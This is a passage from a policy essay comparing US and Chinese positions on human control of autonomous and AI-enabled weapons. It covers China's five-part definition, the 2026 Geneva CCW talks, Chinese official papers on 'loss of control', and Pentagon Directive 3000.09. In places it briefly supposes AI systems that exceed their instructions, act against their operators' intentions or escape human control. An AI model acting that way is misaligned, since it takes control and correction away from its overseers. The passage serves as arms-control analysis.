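5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must meet all five tests to be banned, almost none would be. A drone that flies to a district, looks for armoured vehicles and attacks any it finds is lethal, and nobody chooses its targets after launch. But if its operator can call it back, it fails the third test. If it attacks only things that resemble armoured vehicles, it fails the fourth, and if engineers fixed its software before the flight, it fails the fifth. Failing any one of these would put it outside China's ban, even though it is an autonomous weapon on the ordinary definition.

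The prohibited weapon is also one that no competent army would want, because its commanders couldn't switch it off and it would kill their own soldiers as readily as the enemy's. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon with the fourth characteristic would be unlawful even without a new treaty, and China would give up very little by accepting the ban.

Weapons in the acceptable category may be highly autonomous if they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war. Here "human control" comes close to meaning the ability to stop a weapon, so a human on the loop would be enough, without one in the loop. It would also allow the sleeping soldiers' anti-drone laser, if someone were awake and able to switch it off.

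A wider reading is possible, in which any one of the five characteristics makes a weapon unacceptable. The second alone would then forbid every weapon that operates without a person from launch to impact. Beijing has not ruled out either reading. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described its position on autonomous weapons to the AFP news agency as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

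Other proposals would forbid much more. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, and any that armies design or use to attack people directly. The second ban would cover a drone that hunts infantry, even if its operator could recall it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that, in the consultations before the expert group's 2026 sessions, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow "meaningful human control" or, in an alternative wording, context-appropriate human judgement and control. The alternative lets the amount of control vary with the situation, so a government could argue that in a fast air battle the appropriate amount is close to none.

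### The September text

These arguments take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group had the task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning material that diplomats could later turn into a treaty or something weaker.

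According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Austrian news.at article *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* says the text includes a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which had been one of the main points of dispute for years. China and the United States both belong to the convention, so neither blocked the definition.

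That is limited progress. A definition settles which weapons the talks cover, but not which of them states must give up. China could accept a broad definition of an autonomous weapon and still insist that only the few with all five characteristics it has listed are unacceptable.

An earlier draft at the September session required a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed that requirement. It would have been close to the kind of conventional limit that the race argument is used to oppose, because it put a human decision before each attack on a target that AI had picked. The article does not describe China as taking part in the deletion.

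This doesn't show that China would have accepted the requirement. China's own definition suggests that it would have disliked the rule, and a delegation that expects others to strike out a sentence has no reason to object as well. But the American delegates objected to the rule itself and were not responding to a Chinese refusal.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's member states hold a review conference every five years, and the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November was the first to have the expert group's text to consider. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. Of these, 66 belonged to the convention, just over half of its members, and consensus requires every member.

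Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. States held three main views on what should come next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for the same timetable in a joint appeal, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). A larger group of states would have accepted a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a five-year process that would end in a non-binding document at about the time of the next review conference.

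Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last two days. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his choice of villains is predictable, but his sequence of drafts is detailed and specific:

- By Thursday evening the draft's main parts were all in square brackets, the diplomats' sign for wording still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
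- On Friday afternoon delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few of them seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
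- By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version, and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. States now have until 2028 to elaborate the instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A mandate to negotiate a protocol presumes that the result will be law, whereas states can elaborate an instrument for two years and finish with a list of good practices.

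Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold treats Washington and Moscow as partners who weakened the text and got what they wanted. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had filibustered in bad faith while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). These accounts are compatible, since the United States could negotiate politely for a weak text while Russia resisted any text at all, and the weak text would be the natural compromise. US allies South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement.

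The Guardian lists China among the states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". In a list reproduced by news.at, Lex International, the treaty campaign, names the main opponents of negotiations as the United States, Russia, India and Israel, but not China.

I would not make much of the Guardian's phrase, however. The same sentence covers "European and NATO states" in general, but the report elsewhere names Britain, France and Germany among those who resisted, so "willingness" evidently includes some governments that did not want to be bound.

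The American delegates, who remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty, told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in Shenzhen that week. Bessent had also connected the talks with weapons, on television, but he claimed that the two leaders had agreed, whereas the delegates claimed only that the leaders had discussed the subject. Washington was using the conversation in place of a rule that it could have helped to write that same week.

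### What votes and signatures can show

Because the Geneva talks required consensus and Russia was certain to object, China could support a protocol with little risk of getting one. Its support therefore doesn't show what it would have done if Russia had given way at 3:30 in the morning. China might have signed a strong text, or spent the next two years insisting on its five characteristics.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. The United States switched sides in its votes between 2023 and 2026, after Biden was succeeded by Trump, who opposes international regulation of AI in general. A vote against a resolution may therefore reflect hostility to the United Nations as much as a plan to build a particular weapon. China's refusal in Seoul looked like a rejection of human control over nuclear weapons until Xi affirmed the principle of human control two months later.

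The record is more useful for testing the race argument's claim that the United States refuses limits because China does. In Geneva the United States opposed binding rules that China said it was willing to discuss, and helped delete a human check that China is not reported to have opposed. An American official could fairly reply that China's willingness means little while its definition exempts nearly every weapon it might build. But that is also a reason to negotiate over the definition, since defending its five characteristics in a drafting session would require the Chinese delegation to say which weapons it wanted to keep.

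Treaty supporters may now leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, without a consensus rule. Løvold thinks they will have to. They would get a stronger text, but the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons could stay out, and a treaty without them would not reassure the United States and China about each other.

### Where experts would put the next limits

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai suggested a different route in September 2026, in proposals published together as Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the Washington summit. The two specialists take part in an unofficial US–China dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since October 2019. The dialogue cannot commit either government, but its work helps inform official discussions,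 according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

Sisson's main proposal was that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and control or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the country under attack could struggle to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

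Jiang proposed explicitly prohibiting AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. The first prohibition restates the Lima statement more firmly. The second goes further because it would also cover attacks with non-nuclear weapons. Software that breaks into a command network is a conventional weapon, or close to one, so a rule against letting it attack on its own would be a very narrow limit on conventional weapons.

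The idea is plausible because its scope is small. Neither government could easily tell its public that it wants to let a machine blind the other side's nuclear forces. The limits would be difficult to enforce, since a government that suffered such an attack would have to work out whether a person had ordered it. They also would not cover the drones and missiles over which the Geneva talks broke down.

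Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, with much the same purpose as the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on later that month. He described how one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and how the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

The existing military hotline gives little reason for optimism. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. She doubts that any Chinese official would talk to the Americans before the top leadership had decided on a response, which could take days or longer. Jiang's sequence might be over in minutes. A hotline could still help if a duty officer could send a prearranged message without permission, but Freeman's account suggests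 that it would be hard to get Beijing to give a junior officer that authority.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, came close to their spirit when he told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, so that department is an obvious one to take up the proposals. In Washington, several bodies share the subject, including the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon.

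Perry World House is more hopeful about nuclear-related limits than about other kinds, and has begun a project to find measures that Beijing might accept. In response to the common objection that AI changes too fast for agreements, its researchers argue that armed forces absorb the technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. They also note that commercial companies develop much of the technology, so some testing standards are already public, and an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The argument about slow adoption is more convincing for large command systems, which take years to build and approve, than for cheap drones, whose makers can change the software overnight.

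Whatever limit the governments consider next, they will have to define "human control". Jiang called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because the two countries could otherwise use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. In China's working paper, for example, the power to suspend a weapon largely satisfies the requirement for human control, while an American reader of the same words might think of a person approving each strike. The dialogue's members met the same problem and, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, decided they needed two parallel glossaries, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese, so that each side could see what the other meant.

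## What Chinese official papers and experts say about losing control

Researchers at Tsinghua University's CISS, the centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, found that "loss of control" had no established meaning in Chinese writing on AI. Their *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) starts instead from the everyday word 失控, the opposite of control. In their account, control requires a clear and accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct what it is doing. Control fails if the thing stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or if people lose the power to operate and manage it.

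The term for losing control can apply to people as well as machines, so it covers both an AI system acting against its operators' intentions and an army that stops obeying its political leaders. It fits accidental escalation less well, because two armies can follow their rules and still stumble into a war. When a Chinese official writes that something must stay under control, only the context can show which danger the official means.

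### Official papers from 2021 to 2025

At the weapons convention's review conference in Geneva in December 2021, Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a paper proposing rules for military AI. He called it China's first such proposal, according to Xinhua (2021).

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) that "relevant" weapon systems "must be under human control", with efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". It required human control but only an effort to make suspension possible, and it did not explain which systems were "relevant". The ministry also urged countries to prevent "strategic miscalculation" and the "escalation of conflicts", and not to use technologies prematurely if they might cause serious harm. So it was concerned about both accidental escalation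 and weapons that do not follow human commands. The paper did not mention nuclear weapons.

Li submitted the paper before the United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and nearly three years before Lima. So China did not take up the idea of human control of weapons because Biden asked. China did not invent the idea either, since diplomats in Geneva had argued about it for years. But the paper contains no earlier version of the Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons.

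The Lima sentence on military AI has a Chinese precedent. In a 2021 paper, China's foreign ministry called on countries to develop and apply military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", and the same phrase appears in the White House readout of the Lima meeting. The Chinese paper is stronger because it covers applying the technology as well as developing it. Given the shared wording, the Chinese side most likely proposed that sentence and the American side the nuclear one. The main Chinese readout may have left out the military sentence because Beijing had already been repeating it for three years.

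In October 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a broader text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In a paragraph about testing, explainability and traceability, it calls on the organisations that research and build AI to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The danger addressed there is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions. Military use gets one sentence, the familiar one about a prudent and responsible attitude. Xi repeated the phrase about human control almost word for word in Shenzhen in 2026, which makes it more likely that Bessent mistook a general remark for a military promise.

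The Initiative was aimed mainly at foreign governments. The United Nations' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opens with a letter from Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, asking the secretary-general to circulate the Initiative to the General Assembly. The document also contains an objection to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

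The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is better evidence of what Chinese officials tell each other. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released it, and experts from laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes its call for a human control system at critical stages of AI systems, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures again address the danger of a system escaping its operators' control. The framework is non-binding guidance for civilian regulators and companies.

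The drafters also warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They mean that terrorists could learn from an AI model how to make such weapons. This warning has nothing to do with who orders a nuclear launch, but someone searching Chinese documents for both "nuclear" and "loss of control" could easily mistake it for support for the Lima statement.

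Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at a Chinese audience, so it probably reflects what its drafters think. It does have an official English translation, and version 1.0 was supposed to carry out the 2023 Initiative. But the regulator released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, when the UN General Assembly was only a week away. Ten days after the release, the standards body began work on a formal standard for grading AI risks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that extreme risks, such as AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour, were among the most important additions. China Daily, a state newspaper in English, gave foreign readers a different emphasis, quoting an expert who said the measures showed China's "openness and willingness to cooperate".

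The framework covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the top concern. They also judge that Beijing gives more weight to developing AI than to its dangers, in both rhetoric and practice.

In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first arms control white paper in twenty years. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares it with the white papers of 1995 and 2005 and finds that the chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI is new. The white paper says that relevant weapons should be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". "Unauthorized" could refer to a drone that attacks the wrong target or to an officer who sends it without permission. The white paper also says that human beings,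 not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. Mao Zedong made that point in 1938, so repeating it reveals little about the government's views on AI.

The white paper discusses nuclear command in a separate passage, which does not mention AI. It says that strict rules and reliable technical means prevent any "unauthorized or accidental launch", and that nuclear units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission exactly. The passage is concerned with disobedience and accidents. The white paper also lists past promises, including a 1998 declaration with the United States that neither would target its nuclear weapons at the other, and the five-power statement of January 2022, for which it gives China credit. It does not list the Lima statement, which was then a year old.

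That omission is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has adopted human control of nuclear launches as its own cause. The drafters may have seen little point in citing an understanding with a president who had left office, or they may have thought that a machine launching Chinese missiles was too far-fetched to need a denial.

| Document | Operative words | Loss of control in which sense | Nuclear use decision |
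|---|---|---|---|
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, position paper, December 2021 | "must be under human control" | Accidental escalation, and AI acting against its operators' intentions | Absent |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | AI acting against its operators' intentions | Absent |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer | "humans retain the final decision-making authority" | AI acting against its operators' intentions | Absent from the passages they quote |
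| China's State Council Information Office, arms control white paper, November 2025 | "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | AI acting against its operators' intentions, or erosion of political command | Reserved for the Central Military Commission, with no mention of AI |

### What military and academic authors worry about

Chinese military writers expect AI to transform war, and most of them look forward to it. The PLA's term is "intelligentized" warfare, the stage after mechanization and the adoption of information technology. Xi told the 2017 Party congress to speed it up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), which draws on articles by Chinese writers, found the PLA planning for a battlefield dominated by AI and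 autonomy. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* said China's aim for generative AI is to "seize the commanding heights of future military competition".

The fullest study of the doubts that accompany this ambition is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). Bresnick searched China's main database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022, read the 130 relevant ones in full, and recorded the complaints and recommendations in the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 came from authors with no stated affiliation or from elsewhere. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state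 bodies.

These authors expect AI to sharpen surveillance, speed up the cycle from observation to action, and gradually take soldiers off the battlefield. They also distrust the AI they have, which they describe as "weak", good at narrow tasks with clear limits but unable to tell a combatant from a civilian. Several object that nobody can explain why a neural network reached its conclusion, so a commander cannot know when to believe it. By the Tsinghua standard, a commander who cannot assess the system he is supposed to correct has lost part of his control.

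Some articles connect these faults with nuclear weapons. One author warned that using algorithms that are hard to explain would be risky in nuclear command and control or early warning. Others feared that biased algorithms would cause false alarms, or that a cyberattack or an autonomous weapon could strike nuclear command systems and cause a crisis. Most of the authors thought new technologies could make the nuclear balance less stable, encouraging pre-emptive strikes and making escalation harder to manage. The latest of these articles appeared nearly two years before the Lima statement.

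Chinese writers worry less about AI that people can't control. Bresnick's examples include a warning that people may not be able to control AI systems completely, which could endanger society, and a call for restrictions on military AI because it might not be controllable. He gives eight examples of worries about explainability and only two about controllability. He did not count how often each worry occurred, but the imbalance in his examples fits the rest of his account, in which Chinese writers mostly fear false alarms, bad advice and equipment failures.

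Much of the worry is about losing battles. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train AI on, and some of that is on paper. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA seldom digitizes these records. Others pointed out that engineers cannot test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Chinese authors usually respond by asking for better data, standards and tests, and at least one expert urged caution in using military AI at all. Bresnick finds that these authors seem to favour building the weapons despite their fears.

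One of their remedies conflicts with official policy. Drones lose contact with their operators when an enemy jams the radio link, and underwater vehicles can hardly communicate over long distances. Some authors therefore want more autonomy, so that the vehicles can continue alone. But a drone that keeps fighting after it loses its link cannot receive an order to stop, and the foreign ministry said in 2021 that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

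### How far to trust a controlled press

Chinese authors who criticize the PLA take a professional risk, which makes their criticism more credible than their praise. Bresnick relies on this when he reads recommendations as veiled criticism. For example, an author who calls for better sensors probably thinks the present ones are bad. He also argues that these authors had little reason to mislead, since they were writing in Chinese for other specialists.

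His method has weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges. Censors can remove an article, and authors can censor themselves. Many authors have no access to secret programmes, and those who do would not write about them. He does not claim that any of the authors influence the PLA. He picked the 59 articles, a little under half of the 130, because they discuss obstacles, so "most authors" in his findings means most of a group chosen for its doubts.

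Complaints can also be self-serving. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association wrote that Chinese sensors lagged well behind the best foreign ones, then asked for an industrial policy to fund the companies that make sensor materials. Some worries may be borrowed, though still sincere, since the Chinese authors follow American military AI closely and several of their concerns would be familiar in the Pentagon. The sample also ends in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so it captures fears about image recognition and drone software better than fears about the much more capable systems of 2026.

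Silence from Chinese experts is harder to interpret than criticism, because nuclear command is among the most sensitive subjects in China. An author who believed that the Rocket Force trusted its warning software too much would have good reason not to say so. The government chose the wording of each official paper, so the papers are good evidence of what Beijing wants others to hear but weak evidence of what Xi believes. The most informative texts are those in which Chinese officials give other Chinese officials instructions that require spending. The 2025 framework comes closest to this, but it covers civilian AI.

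### Keeping authority at the top

The PLA is the Communist Party's army, and the Party's command over it is the first principle of Chinese military politics. Sheehan and Singer see the same concern for Party control in the civilian framework, where they find a fear that AI could escape human control and "therefore the party's". "Human control" in a Chinese document may therefore mean control by the Party specifically.

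This could make the PLA slower to use AI. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit what it gains from decision support. Software that gives a brigade commander a plan in seconds saves little time if he must wait an hour for permission to carry it out.

Centralization can also make AI more attractive. Commanders at headquarters who can see a whole battlefield and direct each unit have less need to trust the officers in between, and software can't join a faction as a general can. Xi's purge of senior officers suggests that he thinks about the risk of disloyalty. A leader in his position might insist that no machine may order a nuclear launch and still prefer an obedient drone swarm to an officer who might act on his own views.

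### Three readings of Chinese motives

The evidence supports three explanations of why China affirmed human control.

The most straightforward explanation is that Chinese officials fear accidents. The journal articles support this, as does the 2021 position paper, which warned about miscalculation and which the ministry issued before any American request. An expert in the *PLA Daily* warned about nuclear false alarms the same year. But China's refusal to endorse the Seoul text counts against this explanation. Accidents tend to start in warning and planning, which only the Seoul text covered, so a government that feared them should have preferred it. Secrecy may explain the refusal, but that would mean Beijing valued secrecy more than protection against accidents.

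Concern for Party command better explains what the Lima statement covers and leaves out. The statement reserves the final order for a human, as China's own system reserves it for the top leaders, and it doesn't limit warning software or conventional drones. The white paper's insistence on exact obedience from nuclear units also supports this explanation. But the explanation is largely inferred from China's political system. None of Bresnick's examples of Chinese doubts about AI concern the Party's authority, though Chinese journal articles would be unlikely to question the PLA's loyalty.

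Others think the position requires no sacrifice from China and makes Washington look bad. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, concludes that Beijing submitted the 2021 paper to present itself as a responsible power. In that paper, the ministry told countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" and opposed "man-made barriers" in technology, both long-standing complaints about the United States. In its white paper on arms control, China accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute superiority. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* describes how hard the drafters worked to reconcile China's growing arsenal with its responsible image.

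The propaganda reading fits the position papers and the Initiative, but it explains the Lima statement poorly. The United States made the nuclear commitment first, and China had embarrassed itself by declining a version of it in Seoul. If Beijing had then affirmed the commitment for propaganda, the white paper would have been the natural place to boast about it, but the white paper omits it.

Engineers may fear accidents while the leadership worries about command and diplomats look for a chance to criticize Washington. There is good evidence that specialists fear accidents, and the leaders are probably more concerned with Party command. The specialists published their concern before Washington asked Beijing for the Lima sentence, so they were not responding to that request. But no official Chinese paper from these years applies the principle of human control to nuclear launches.

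China's motive matters because it affects how long a promise would last. A government that fears accidents has reason to keep a limit even if nobody can check. One that cares about the Party's command of the military would keep the nuclear limit for as long as the Party rules, but might have no interest in a rule that gives a sergeant the final say over a drone. A government that took the position because it required no sacrifice would drop it once it did.

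A hotline for AI incidents would help show whether Beijing cares more about preventing accidents or keeping central command. If it let a duty officer use the hotline without asking permission, it would be giving up a little central command to reduce the risk of an accident. A government concerned above all with command would refuse, and the unanswered calls about the balloon in 2023 suggest Beijing might. If China accepted human control over warning and planning software, as the Seoul text required, its fear of accidents would look stronger than its attachment to secrecy.

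Washington could test whether China would accept limits on its own weapons by offering to make the 2021 sentence on suspending weapons at any time a binding rule for both countries. China would then have to either reject its own wording or give up drones that keep fighting after the radio link fails, which some of its engineers want. The rule would affect American weapons too, which may be why no American official has made the offer.

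## What each military would give up: nuclear command and conventional weapons

Neither military gave up any weapons or sensors because of the Lima statement or, as far as outsiders know, any plans. Under a rule requiring a person to approve every attack with conventional weapons, both would lose some capability, mainly the ability to keep fighting after an enemy jams their radio links. The size of that loss is uncertain because neither government discloses which of its weapons can already choose targets.

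### Nuclear launch

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In October 2024, a framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 reinforced that promise by barring agencies from using AI to remove the human from steps critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It orders a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, and officials could have restored the prohibition in either. The 2022 promise did not depend on Biden's memorandum, but it is only a statement of policy, which a later review can drop.

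General Cotton has given an assurance that Strategic Command would use AI to speed up human decisions, but he has an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check it. The evidence that China has not delegated or automated launch decisions is weaker still, because Cunningham, Richter and Tom had to rely on doctrine, published research and the Party's habits of command.

China's work on early warning is easier to see. Launching on warning, before the attacker's warheads land, requires quick detection, leaders who can decide within minutes, and missiles with their warheads already attached. The Pentagon's estimate of a three-to-four-minute alert covers only detection. It is also an intelligence judgement about a rival, made by a department that uses China's progress to justify its budget. Kristensen and colleagues, who don't have that incentive, think that most of the Chinese force still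 does not keep warheads attached to its missiles.

A leader who fears dying before he can retaliate doesn't need a machine to give the order. He could delegate the launch in advance, or he could pay for earlier warning and decide for himself. China has been paying for earlier warning. The United States can rely on its submarines to survive an attack, so its president doesn't need such a machine either. Affirming human control of the launch therefore took nothing away from either country's nuclear force. The broader American wording might have restricted the warning software that both countries want.

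### The American rule for conventional weapons

The US Department of Defense has regulated autonomous weapons since 2012. Its current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander could exercise judgement by deciding that a drone may hunt armoured vehicles in one valley for two hours, without ever seeing the vehicles it attacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the previous version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 revision didn't change either point.

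The directive is stricter about predictability. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Engineers must test the weapon against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and show that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, so the directive allows some risk.

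Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the undersecretary for research and engineering in the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second. Emil Michael, who defended autonomous counterattack on the podcast, holds the research post. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for "urgent military need."

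Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, and the directive does not apply to others at all.

| System | Example | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A homing missile fired at a tank that a soldier chose | No |
| Supervised weapon that attacks objects to defend a base or crewed vehicle against urgent or massed attack | A laser that shoots down drones over a base | No |
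| Supervised weapon that attacks objects to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles | A gun on an uncrewed boat that hits incoming drones | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that finds drones and cuts their radio links | No |
| Other autonomous weapon | A drone that searches for trucks or soldiers and attacks them | Yes, twice |
| Cyber tool, mine or unarmed platform | An unarmed underwater drone that follows submarines | The directive does not apply |

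The cases Michael favours, incoming missiles and drones over a base, resemble the defensive exemptions, which still require a design that lets an operator intervene. A limit on conventional weapons that copied these exemptions would leave most of this defensive work unrestricted and mainly restrict weapons that search for targets.

An operator can also satisfy the directive by choosing a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, and letting the weapon select which tanks to hit. The operator may choose a whole class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, only if the weapon goes through review as an autonomous weapon. A rule requiring a person to approve each target would therefore affect some weapons that the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous.

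Outsiders, including Chinese officials reading American promises, can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies any of this. In 2023 its officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). One of the few firm statements about current weapons comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

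In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of ten officials, each responsible for one Pentagon AI project. The projects' tasks included identifying targets, processing surveillance and assisting tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and the principles are separate from Directive 3000.09. But the officials had little reason to exaggerate their own failings, and the office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten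 positions.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The White House justified the change with a version of the race argument. It claimed that competitors were using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" and that previous administrations had slowed American adoption with bureaucracy. The White House named no competitor, gave no example, and had an interest in the conclusion.

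The memorandum does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That is close to the Tsinghua researchers' definition of control as assessment plus correction, and to the Chinese foreign ministry's emphasis on being able to suspend a weapon. All three would allow a machine to attack without prior human approval, as long as a person could stop it afterwards. The published American and Chinese standards are therefore closer to each other than either is to a rule requiring such approval.

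In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the speed of the revision and asked how it would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops by mistake. He warned that a serious accident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident. This military argument for caution holds whether or not China accepts any limit.

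Others wanted the update to fix the definitions. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed a larger change, extending the directive to targeting software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon already relies on similar software. In March 2026 it made Maven Smart System, which supports intelligence and targeting, a formal programme with its own place in the budget. CSIS argues that software commanding hundreds of drones makes the lethal decision even if each drone only follows its orders. Its definition would subject more of the American arsenal to review, although the article also urges the Pentagon to experiment with autonomy faster.

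It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. If it has issued a new directive, it could have kept the phrase about human judgment and still changed policy a great deal by widening the exemptions or dropping one of the two reviews.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

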